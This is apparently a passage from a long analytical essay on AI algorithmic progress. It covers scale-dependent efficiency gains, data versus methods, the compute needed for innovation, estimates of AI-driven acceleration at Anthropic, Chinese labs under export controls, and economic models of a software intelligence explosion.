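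Sanderson and colleagues' own experiments were limited. They trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for a twelfth of the usual number of steps, and did not test mixture-of-experts models or compare the Transformer with anything older. The only compute-dependent methods they tested were sparse attention and a technique that saves memory by sharing part of the attention calculation. These gave gains of 0.52 and 0.67 at the smaller size and 0.96 and 0.93 at the larger, where a gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient. The gains rose with model size, as expected, but by these figures neither method beat the baseline at either size.

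The published results are also inconsistent. At the larger size, both methods reached a slightly lower loss than the baseline in the same number of steps, which should mean a gain of at least 1 by the paper's definition.

The methods that were supposed to be independent of compute did not behave as predicted either. Three of them together gave a gain of 3.5 at the smaller size but only 1.8 at the larger. If that decline continued, they would add almost nothing to a large model. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, either here or for the rise in the other group.

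Evidence on mixture-of-experts models suggests that Gundlach and colleagues may have underestimated the effect of scale. They treated the gain from these models as a constant factor of about 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, cites one study that estimated a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations and another that estimated a 20-fold gain at 10^20. Both studies found that the gain grows with compute, but the larger estimate is for the smaller scale, so neither gives a precise correction. If the gain does grow, a developer who trains the same mixture-of-experts design with more compute every year would appear to make progress even when compared with dense Transformers.

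Forethought also separates the effect of an invention from the effect of scale by holding compute constant. In the first version of the LSTM study, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 at the compute leading developers used, doubling about every seven months. At a constant 10^18 operations, the same inventions raised efficiency only 155-fold, doubling it every 13 months. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, which a developer can do only once. The study's current version has lower estimates, which would change both figures.

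### A long way beyond the experiments

Most of the 3,360-fold gain comes from a part of the curve that nobody has tested. In his review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho called this a heroic extrapolation. The experiments used between 10^13 and 10^18 operations, but the estimates extend to about 10^23, at least five orders of magnitude further. Gundlach and colleagues fitted their curves only to results above 10^16 operations, and the LSTM runs in the first version stayed below 10^17, so the LSTM's exponent rested on roughly a tenfold range of compute. The current version adds larger LSTMs, which widens that range only a little.

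A small error in the exponents becomes very large over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller and then 25% larger, while keeping the loss at 10^16 operations at its measured value, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent without anchoring the curve to a measured result, the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but those curves fit the experiments badly. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case. The experiments therefore support the claim that scale matters more strongly than they support any particular total.

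Extrapolation from small models has misled this field before. Later researchers traced the mistaken advice of Kaplan and colleagues partly to the small size of the models in that study. The advice was nearly right at the scale they tested, and following it wasted a lot of compute only at larger scales.

The choice of LSTM is another source of doubt. Gundlach and colleagues used a standard one-layer design with settings from 2017 and left out variants developed after 2018. They made reasonable efforts to be fair. They tested a two-layer LSTM, which did worse at every size, and they dropped the usual practice of switching off random units during training, which improved a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. But that improvement also shows how much a single setting can matter. Researchers took about five years after the Transformer's invention to learn how to scale it properly, and few have put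 similar effort into LSTMs. A better recipe could raise the LSTM's exponent and shrink the gap. Similarly, the optimiser SGD looked much worse than its rivals until researchers found settings that suited it.

Other studies give mixed support. Gundlach and colleagues cite Droppo and Elibol, who also found, in work on speech, that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs. But Bansal and colleagues found that Transformers and Transformer-LSTM hybrids improve at similar rates with more data. Larger experiments could settle much of this. Anson Ho says the project used such small models because it was short of computing power.

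### Better data as a rival explanation

Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same dataset, so their experiments could not detect any gain from better data. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data accounts for most of the progress, at least in recent years. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model that has almost the same design and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but does far better on tests. He attributes nearly all of the difference to its data. Developers have moved from loosely filtered web pages to text that people or other models wrote for the tasks that matter. Scale AI and Surge AI each earn about $1 billion a year, mostly from labelling data for AI laboratories.

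Millidge compares newer models to a child whose parents have prepared it for one exam since birth, and older models to a child who grew up in the jungle. The prepared child does much better on the exam but has no more natural ability. Llama 2, an older model, might still know more about things that aren't tested, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

He admitted that he had no detailed evidence, and proposed training old and new designs on both old and new data, with the same compute, to see which change matters more. A year later, Patel and Han (2026) reported a very similar test in *pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 operations. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. At the largest budget, six years of better data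 gave a 12-fold gain on a set of ten fairly easy tests, and six years of better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

Multiplying the separate gains from data and recipes gives 44, but when Patel and Han changed both together, the gain was 1.57 times a year, or only about 15 times over six years. They describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explained 88% of the variation in test scores. Measured in compute, however, the gains overlap, as the gains from the Transformer's parts did in the ablations.

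Their result also depends on the tests. The Pile, which includes medical papers, court opinions and computer code, did worse than the older collection of web pages recommended on Reddit, as one would expect on tests that consist mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. Tests of programming would probably rank the collections differently.

Gains from data may also shrink with scale. Patel and Han suggest that small models have little capacity to spare for poor text, while large ones can absorb almost any text. Forethought cites a paper claiming that filtering data helps when compute is scarce but does harm when there is enough of it. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study in which most common web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency at 10^20 to 10^22 operations, although the study's own new dataset gave a tenfold gain.

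The results for data and for scale conflict less than they appear to. Patel and Han's earliest recipe was already a Transformer, so the largest change in the LSTM study happened before their period began. The two studies also used different measures. Better training data helps a model only a little in predicting a fixed collection of ordinary text, which is how Ho and colleagues and Gundlach and colleagues measured progress, but it helps much more on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Data is therefore a good explanation for the fast rates that researchers have measured on such tests, but a poor one for the 22,000-fold estimate.

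Byrnes also gives data the largest share of nanochat's hundredfold gain over GPT-2, a factor of 8, compared with 5 for better learning algorithms and 2.5 for more efficient use of the chips. He chose these numbers, rather than measuring them, to show that his account could fit the total.

A more telling case comes from a comment on his essay. On one test of common sense, DeepMind's Gopher models from 2021 needed about a tenth as much compute as two families of models from 2023. The commenter saw no obvious difference in algorithms to explain this and took it as evidence of undocumented gains. Byrnes pointed out that DeepMind had about twenty times as much text from books. Nobody has run the experiment that would decide between these explanations, but under either one, a model's date can be a poor guide to the quality of its methods and data.

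Progress since 2023 is also hard to explain by scale alone. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) noted that, apart from Grok 3 and the short-lived GPT-4.5, AI companies did not seem to have released models with much more training compute than GPT-4, which was then two years old, yet models had improved a great deal. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, made the same observation about the year before February 2026, and thought that better data explained it more easily than scale-dependent methods did. He was not fully persuaded by the data explanation either, because some studies that tried to exclude models trained on other models' outputs still found very fast progress.

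Reasoning models complicate this argument. Developers train them by rewarding correct answers, which works only if the model already answers correctly some of the time. Forethought reports that small models stop improving much earlier under this training than large ones, though nobody has measured how the gain varies with compute. If the method needs a large model, it could still bring rapid progress while compute is flat, because large models already existed when developers learned to use the method. That progress would still have depended on growth in compute, but on growth from several years earlier.

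### The same growth measured twice

If the LSTM results hold at large scale, part of the steady progress measured in methods comes from growth in compute, which is then counted twice. This would explain why the trend looks so smooth even though large changes of method are rare, since compute grew steadily and the gain from the Transformer grew with it.

Multiplying growth in compute by the measured improvement in methods still gives the right total for the past, because researchers estimated that improvement from models that had used the growing compute. It gives the wrong total if compute grows at a different rate. Suppose compute has grown fivefold a year and methods appear to have improved threefold. With the LSTM and Transformer exponents, fivefold growth in compute would by itself raise the measured gain about 1.9-fold a year, leaving about 1.6-fold for new methods and better data. If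 growth in compute then slowed to twofold, a forecaster who kept the threefold rate would expect effective compute to grow sixfold a year. The correct figure would be about 4.2-fold, because scale would also contribute less to the measured gain in methods.

This gives limited support to the view that better hardware leads to better methods. More compute made the Transformer more valuable, as faster chips had done for neural networks before 2012, but that doesn't show that more compute led to its invention. The Chinchilla correction is a better example of compute leading to a discovery, if Byrnes is right that researchers noticed the mistake once training runs were large enough to make it expensive.

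The objection that hardware does not determine methods also holds. Somebody still had to invent the Transformer, and more chips would not have raised the LSTM's exponent from 0.067 to 0.093. If a forecaster in 2016 had known exactly how much compute developers would have in 2026 and had extended the LSTM's curve to that date, they would have badly underestimated the models of 2026.

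## How much compute it takes to find better methods

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that all the experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations, on one machine with eight graphics processors. The compute used in one of today's largest training runs would be enough to repeat them more than two million times. If every important method took this little compute to find, the supply of chips would have little influence on when people find them. But the published experiments are only part of the compute required, because somebody also has to learn which ideas still work in a large model.

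### Small trials and large models

A change that helps a small model may help a large one much less, as Sanderson and colleagues found when they combined three techniques. Other problems appear only in long training runs.

The Muon optimiser was cheap to discover but took much more work to scale up. It came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss on eight graphics processors as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half. Each attempt costs at most about $20 in chip rental. When the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI tried Muon on larger models, it had to add weight decay, which keeps the model's weights small, and adjust the size of each update. Kimi K2, its trillion-parameter model, needed a further correction because some values in the attention calculation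 kept growing and made training unstable. These problems did not appear in the contest because its models were too small and their training too short.

OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-4.5. In a discussion the company published in April 2025, Alex Paino, who worked on the project's machine learning, recalled that the team had started about two years earlier and had done large trial runs to convince itself that its planned changes would work. Some parts of the design still scaled better or worse than the team expected, which it learned only while training the model itself.

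Such checks can add up to a lot of compute. Suppose a laboratory tries 50 ideas, each at 1% of the compute of its final run, then repeats the five most promising at 10% each. Together, the trials use as much compute as the final run (50 × 1% + 5 × 10% = 100%). If the final run grows fivefold and the trials have to stay at the same fractions of its size, testing the same number of ideas takes five times as much research compute.

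Actual spending seems to tilt further towards exploration. Denain and Wu, drawing on the stock-market listings of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, write that developing a model costs much more than the final training run. The rest of the money goes on experiments at various scales, artificial training data and models the company never releases. Only some of this spending is a search for better methods, so the total development cost overstates the cost of finding them.

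Laboratories can also get more from small trials. Anthropic has a "Science of Scaling" team, and Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* describes the team's work as reducing uncertainty before the company uses the compute. As such a team gets better at predicting large runs from small ones, each idea needs less research compute.

### What 36 innovations cost

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied how much compute discoveries had taken in practice. He started with two models whose developers had described their training in detail: Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. He listed 36 innovations that these models and their predecessors used in pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each one, he added up the operations used in the original paper's experiments and noted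 the speed of the hardware.

| Innovation | What it does | Operations | Hardware speed (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into common pieces of words | 9 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer (2017) | Relates all the words of a passage at once | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| AdamW (2018) | Adjusts the model's numbers during training | 1.8 × 10^19 | 329 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Rescales numbers between calculations more simply | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 |
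| ZeRO (2020) | Spreads the memory needed for training over many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Does the attention calculation with less memory traffic | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |

ZeRO is the reason to list hardware separately. It gives mathematically the same result as the method it replaced, so nobody had to train a whole model to check the result, but its inventors needed many chips to test whether it worked across them. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations.

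Among the others, the number of operations used to develop an innovation grew 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and hardware speed grew 2.1-fold. Barnett estimates that compute per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more on their experiments. The largest training runs have grown faster, about fivefold a year, so published experiments have been shrinking relative to the largest models.

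Barnett then asked how many of these innovations researchers could have developed under a strict limit on compute. About half would have been possible if no project could use more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, which is less than a ten-thousandth of what one of the largest training runs uses now. About half would also have been possible if no project could use more than eight H100s, the Nvidia chip that many developers used in 2023. So many innovations fit within these limits because the compute required varies by several orders of magnitude. Many of the older innovations needed little compute, and some needed so few operations that no limit on operations would have ruled them out.

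The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Under a compute limit, researchers would have run smaller experiments and stopped unpromising ones early, so more than half the innovations might still have been developed. But the share could also be lower, because Barnett counted only the experiments in papers that reported a success. He left out failed attempts, the earlier work each paper built on, and most of the later tests at large scale. He also had no data on secret methods at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and he excluded post-training.

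His count also gives every innovation the same weight, although a few methods produced most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured. The two that contributed most fall on opposite sides of the GPT-2 limit. The Transformer's experiments took about 2% of GPT-2's compute, while training the Chinchilla model alone took about 300 times GPT-2's compute. DeepMind's researchers trained Chinchilla to confirm a rule they had already fitted to more than 400 smaller models, so they might have found the rule with less compute, but with less confidence that it was right.

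If the growth continues, Barnett expects the median innovation of 2028 to need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. Innovations that require real training runs would typically take about 10^24 operations. A limit on compute that would have stopped few discoveries in 2017 could stop most of them by 2028.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

A lab that is short of chips might make up for it with more or better researchers. How well this works depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how much a lab changes its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes. If wages double relative to the price of compute and the lab then uses twice as much compute per researcher, the elasticity is 1. The inputs are called substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

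The consequences are easiest to see in a formula. Let L be research labour, C research compute and P the speed of progress, all equal to 1 at the start, and let the two inputs matter equally:

P = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here σ is the elasticity. If the laboratory gets 100 times as much labour and no more compute, progress becomes about 30 times as fast when σ is 2, and 10 times as fast when σ is 1 (where the formula becomes the square root of L × C). When σ is 0.5, the speed of progress does not quite double, and no amount of extra labour would more than double it. Hardware growth could therefore matter a little or a great deal to the discovery of methods, depending on σ.

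Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate that elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected figures on staff, wages, research compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chooses the cheapest mix of labour and compute for its research, and inferred the elasticity from how the mix changed as prices changed.

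They measured research compute in two ways and got opposite answers. When they counted operations, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute was about 2.6, which makes the two strong substitutes. The elasticity was close to zero, making them almost perfect complements, when they instead counted how many experiments the compute was enough for at the size of the leading models.

The disagreement comes from the growth of the models. Suppose that research compute per researcher rises fourfold, but training a leading model also comes to take four times as much compute. The company appears to have taken advantage of falling prices if we measure research compute in operations, because each researcher has four times as much. If we measure it in full-size experiments, each researcher has the same amount as before. Those experiments have also become more expensive relative to wages,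 yet the company hasn't shifted from experiments towards labour.

The right answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Barnett's catalogue suggests an answer in between, because published experiments have grown only about half as fast as the largest runs on a logarithmic scale. But his catalogue includes a lot of academic work, and Whitfill and Wu were interested in frontier companies.

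Their data are also limited. Four companies over eleven years would give at most 44 observations, and Anthropic and DeepSeek did not exist for most of that period. Outsiders have to estimate much of what the companies spend. If a company hires people and buys chips in the same year because investors have become enthusiastic, the change in its mix of labor and chips is weak evidence about whether one can replace the other.

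A compromise between the two results is to set the elasticity at 1. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses a formula of this kind, in which the speed of progress in methods is proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45

Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast (2^0.55). Doubling compute alone makes it 1.37 times as fast, and doubling both makes it twice as fast. To double the speed with labour alone, a laboratory would need about 3.5 times as much labour.

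Labour here means how fast the whole staff works, not how many people there are. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold acceleration as one in which employees do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Under the formula, that makes methods advance 2.1 times as fast. Greenblatt's estimate for AI progress as a whole is lower, about 1.75-fold, because part of that progress comes from larger training runs. The exponents 0.55 and 0.45 were chosen by judgement rather than measured, and Whitfill and Wu's results are compatible with many other values.

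### Anthropic's faster progress

The formula is now central to a dispute about Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Staff from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate from March 2024 to October 2025. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

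METR considers both figures very uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the public evidence consists of scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. These have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because it tunes its models to tests less than its rivals do. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were 1.3-fold or threefold.

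Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including recent internal models, which the public cannot use, raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He also reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. The company said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. It removed METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and the details of possible bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to judge the role of research compute. Full publication might not settle the question, though, because METR found that much of the removed evidence had several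 plausible interpretations.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be working if AI were responsible for the faster progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. She reasons that training compute supplies part of overall progress and its growth has not accelerated, so methods have to speed up by more than overall progress does. For example, if compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve tenfold, methods must advance 2.7 times as fast to double the rate of overall progress. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.

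She then assumes that labour and research compute matter equally, so progress in methods rises with the square root of labour. Labour must therefore become 4 to 9 times as fast. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research speeds up, which brings her estimate to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report an acceleration of about 12 times.

Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this leaves out the extra compute Anthropic would almost certainly have given its researchers. A company has a strong reason to give researchers more compute when they suddenly test more ideas. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But growth in research compute could still have sped up.

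Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula to estimate the effect. When researchers become K times as productive, each additional chip becomes more useful. If the price of compute and the value of progress stay the same, the company should add chips until its research compute has also grown K-fold. Methods then improve K^0.55 × K^0.45, or K, times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, AI accounts for 55% of the gain and research compute for 45%. METR's 80% splits into 44% for AI and 36% for research compute, which leaves 20% for other causes.

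The weak point is the price of extra research compute, which comes from buying chips or diverting them from customers and training runs. Both get more expensive as a company adds more compute. Tadepalli acknowledges this, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of his post. He calculates that AI's share of the joint gain would reach 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling.

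Tadepalli's headline claim, that AI caused less than half of the whole acceleration, is much more sensitive to the model's assumptions. AI's share rises to half if the cost of additional compute rises by about 15% with each doubling, or if Anthropic made only about three quarters of the ideal increase. However, Tadepalli also cites estimates that AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute. If they spend on each in proportion to what it contributes, labour's exponent should be lower than 0.55, and so should AI's share.

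Tadepalli inferred the increase in research compute from what a sensible company would do. That increase could explain an acceleration only if it was faster than the earlier trend. Anthropic's total computing power was already growing fast before October 2025, and in Cotra's account that growth, along with hiring, kept progress steady while discoveries became harder.

An Anthropic researcher quoted by Barlark said that the bottlenecks were now ideas and compute, no longer code, which supports Tadepalli. But if labour really had become 12 times as fast and research compute had kept up, methods would be advancing 12 times as fast, far more than METR found. If compute had stayed on its old trend, the formula implies that methods would advance about 4 times as fast before discoveries get harder. Either research compute grew much less than Tadepalli expects or Anthropic's staff overestimate how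 much AI helps them. Experienced programmers made that mistake in a trial that METR ran in 2025, thinking AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

The dispute is also partly about how to divide credit between causes whose effects multiply. Suppose AI doubles labour, the company doubles research compute in response, and methods then advance twice as fast. With only the extra compute, they would have advanced 1.37 times as fast as before, and with only the AI, 1.46 times. METR could reasonably credit AI with the whole increase if the company bought the chips only because AI had made them worth buying. But 1.46 is the more useful number for predicting the effect of a chip shortage, because it is the speedup that would remain without the extra compute.

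The companies could settle the factual part. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. It includes a snapshot of the company's own figures, but testing Tadepalli's argument would require a series of figures for research compute from before and after October 2025. Anthropic says it will let outside evaluators monitor such measures. However, Bot Mutiny reports that during METR's visit the company dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and capabilities.

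OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that AI agents were helping its researchers write code faster and run more experiments. It did not expect overall progress to keep pace with those measures, because research has many other potential bottlenecks. A follow-up published in November treats experiments as an output of research, along with code and scores on a capability index. The number of experiments is a better guide to discovery than lines of code, but it can rise because researchers have more compute or because they run smaller tests.

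### Chinese laboratories with fewer chips

The cleanest way to measure the effect of research compute would be to give one of two equally good laboratories far fewer chips and see which found better methods. The closest thing to that experiment is the US export controls that have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

The best-known case is DeepSeek, which trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, less than a tenth of what Meta needed for its largest Llama 3.1 model, and DeepSeek-V3 did as well or better on most tests. DeepSeek's engineers responded to the hardware by scheduling the work so that the chips exchanged data while they were calculating, and by doing much of the arithmetic with less precise numbers.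 They had already invented a way to store what the model has read in 93% less memory than an earlier DeepSeek model used.

This looks like evidence that scarce compute encourages better methods, or at least doesn't prevent them. Barnett makes a similar inference from his catalogue. He thinks export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in China because its laboratories already have enough hardware for the usual kind of innovation. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips supports his view, since it had about twice the speed he expects the median innovation to need in 2028. DeepSeek was short of chips for training models as large as its rivals' and for serving customers, but it had plenty for testing an idea that needed as much compute as the Transformer did.

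The widely reported cost of DeepSeek-V3, about $5.6 million, understates how much compute the discoveries took. It covers only the official training run at an assumed rental price, and DeepSeek said in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments.

The comparison with American laboratories is also seriously confounded, because laboratories with fewer chips can learn from those with more. Epoch AI describes three ways a laboratory with little compute can keep up. It can discover better methods and data faster than its rivals, copy their innovations, or use their models, for instance through distillation. Only the first could put it ahead. A method narrows the gap only if it helps the laboratory with less compute more, since a laboratory with ten times the compute keeps its advantage when both adopt the same improvement.

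DeepSeek has probably done all three. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek had developed five itself, a share that may be too high because developers tend to cite their own work. The other twelve came from elsewhere, so DeepSeek did not have to run the experiments that led to them, including the ones that failed. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models.

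DeepSeek also caught up with OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it. Four months later, DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its training method. DeepSeek's researchers had to work out the details themselves, but they already knew that a large language model could learn to reason at length and that the results would justify the effort. OpenAI had risked its own research compute to find that out.

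Methods that American companies adopted from Chinese laboratories would be better evidence about how much can be discovered with few chips. DeepSeek's compact memory and Moonshot's corrections to Muon are both candidates, since Chinese laboratories developed them and published how they work. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish so little about the design of their models that outsiders can't tell how many such methods they have adopted.

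## Whether methods would keep improving if compute stopped growing

Chinese laboratories had fewer chips than their American rivals, but they could copy methods those rivals had already found. A cleaner test of whether methods depend on hardware would be to stop compute growth for every laboratory. If methods improve independently of compute, they should keep improving at about the same rate. If they improve because training runs get larger and laboratories run more experiments, progress should slow.

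Nobody has observed how AI methods advance when compute stops growing, because compute has grown in every year for which researchers have measured progress in modern AI. Even the recent acceleration that METR found at Anthropic came while the company was adding chips. The evidence comes from a few small experiments and some economic models that researchers fit to data from years when compute was growing.

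The effect also depends on what stops growing. If a chip shortage fixed the total stock of chips, laboratories could still move them between uses. If governments capped the size of individual training runs, research compute could keep growing. The models mostly assume that total compute is fixed.

### A loop that needs no new chips

If the number of researchers stayed fixed along with compute, progress would almost certainly slow, because people tend to find the easy improvements first. The usual measure of how quickly discoveries get harder is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose r is 1 and a laboratory has worked at a steady pace for five years. It would need another five years to double its algorithmic efficiency, and ten more to double it again. Methods have improved faster than that because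 laboratories kept adding people and compute.

AI systems could take the place of the extra people. Better methods let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which then find still better methods. If this loop makes progress accelerate on a fixed stock of chips, the result is called a software intelligence explosion.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains the loop with a toy model. In it, a set of chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. The workforce doubles each time but the work triples, so progress slows. If each doubling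 instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, two researchers can write the next three papers in a month and a half, and progress speeds up.

| Papers for successive doublings | AI researchers | Months for each doubling | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 |
| 2, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.71 |

The same reasoning works for any value of r. Doubling efficiency again requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and the laboratory now has twice as many researchers to do the work. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. When r is 1, the exponent is zero and every doubling takes equally long. When r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and when r is 2, it takes about 0.7 times as long.

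In the bottom row of the table, the time per doubling shrinks so fast that the total approaches eight months, however many doublings we count. Taken literally, the model predicts that efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. In practice some physical limit would stop the growth first, but nobody knows how far away it is.

Progress can still be fast for a while when r is below 1. Forethought considers a case in which AI has just automated all the research, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency rises about 30-fold in under a year. Forethought very roughly equates this with the yearly improvement in leading AI systems in 2025 from hardware, spending and methods together. So even if compute stopped growing and the loop were too weak to sustain itself, AI might still improve for a year about as fast as before.

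The toy model makes the loop look easier than it is because it assumes that AI can do every part of the research, that papers need no experiments and that a new model takes no time to train. Training a leading model takes months, so even very fast researchers could have to wait. Forethought answers that laboratories can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut a training run to a third of its length and leave a tenfold gain for improving the model.

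### Estimating r

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, both on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency and effort both triple in a year, r is 1.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Karthik Tadepalli, 2026) collects the published values, which include 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for image recognition and 1.9 for language models. The language-model figure comes from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, 2025) and has a range of about 1.1 to 3.2. Forethought's own guess was between 1 and 4, partly because most measurements miss the gains from post-training. It used its judgement to lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware.

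It is hard to decide what counts as research effort, and the choice can put r above or below the threshold. Suppose a laboratory's methods improve threefold a year, while its staff grows 2.4-fold and its research compute grows fivefold. If only staff counts, r is about 1.25. If staff and compute count equally, effort grows about 3.5-fold and r falls to about 0.9.

If chips do contribute to progress, r also has to be higher than 1 for progress to accelerate without new chips. Greenblatt's formula gives labour an exponent of 0.55, so doubling labour while compute stays the same speeds up research only 1.46-fold. Progress with fixed compute would then accelerate only if r were above 1/0.55, or about 1.8.

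Forethought reasonably replies that better methods also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a laboratory can train a model of a given ability with half the compute, it can train twice as many such models on the same chips. Both inputs then double and the threshold returns to 1. This argument holds if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed ability, but not if they have to test each idea with a fixed share of their largest training run. Whitfill and Wu reached two opposite answers about whether labour can replace compute because of this same uncertainty.

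AI models that do research would also need the same chips as experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Such an increase need not reduce the number of experiments while total compute is growing, but it would if the total were fixed.

Tadepalli objects to using a single r because it implies that enough weak researchers can always do the work of a brilliant one. He separates efficiency, which determines how much research a chip can do on tasks AI can already handle, from capability, which determines how many of the tasks AI can handle. If only efficiency improves, research is held up by the work that only people can do. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks and do less on each.

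In his model, progress accelerates only if the returns for capability and efficiency are both above 1. He estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. He bases the efficiency estimate on methods improving about 2.5-fold a year while staff grows about 2.4-fold. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of his simulations, though he warns against reading that as the probability of an explosion. His model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers, and deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. Those shortages are the two most plausible ways for fixed compute to hold back methods, so 49% is probably too high for a world where compute stopped growing.

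Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) got a more pessimistic result in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by considering how much AI currently helps with research. They multiply r by how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and by how much more capable AI becomes when methods become more efficient. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without extra staff or compute. They set r at 1 and measure capability with Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. For this loop to sustain itself, each point gained on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15%.

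To see whether it does, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff said in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is too high. But they also think the gain per point has been rising, since a slightly better model would barely have helped researchers at the time of GPT-2. The calculation is a fair argument that the loop was not self-sustaining over those months, but it doesn't show when the loop might become self-sustaining.

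### How growing compute inflates r

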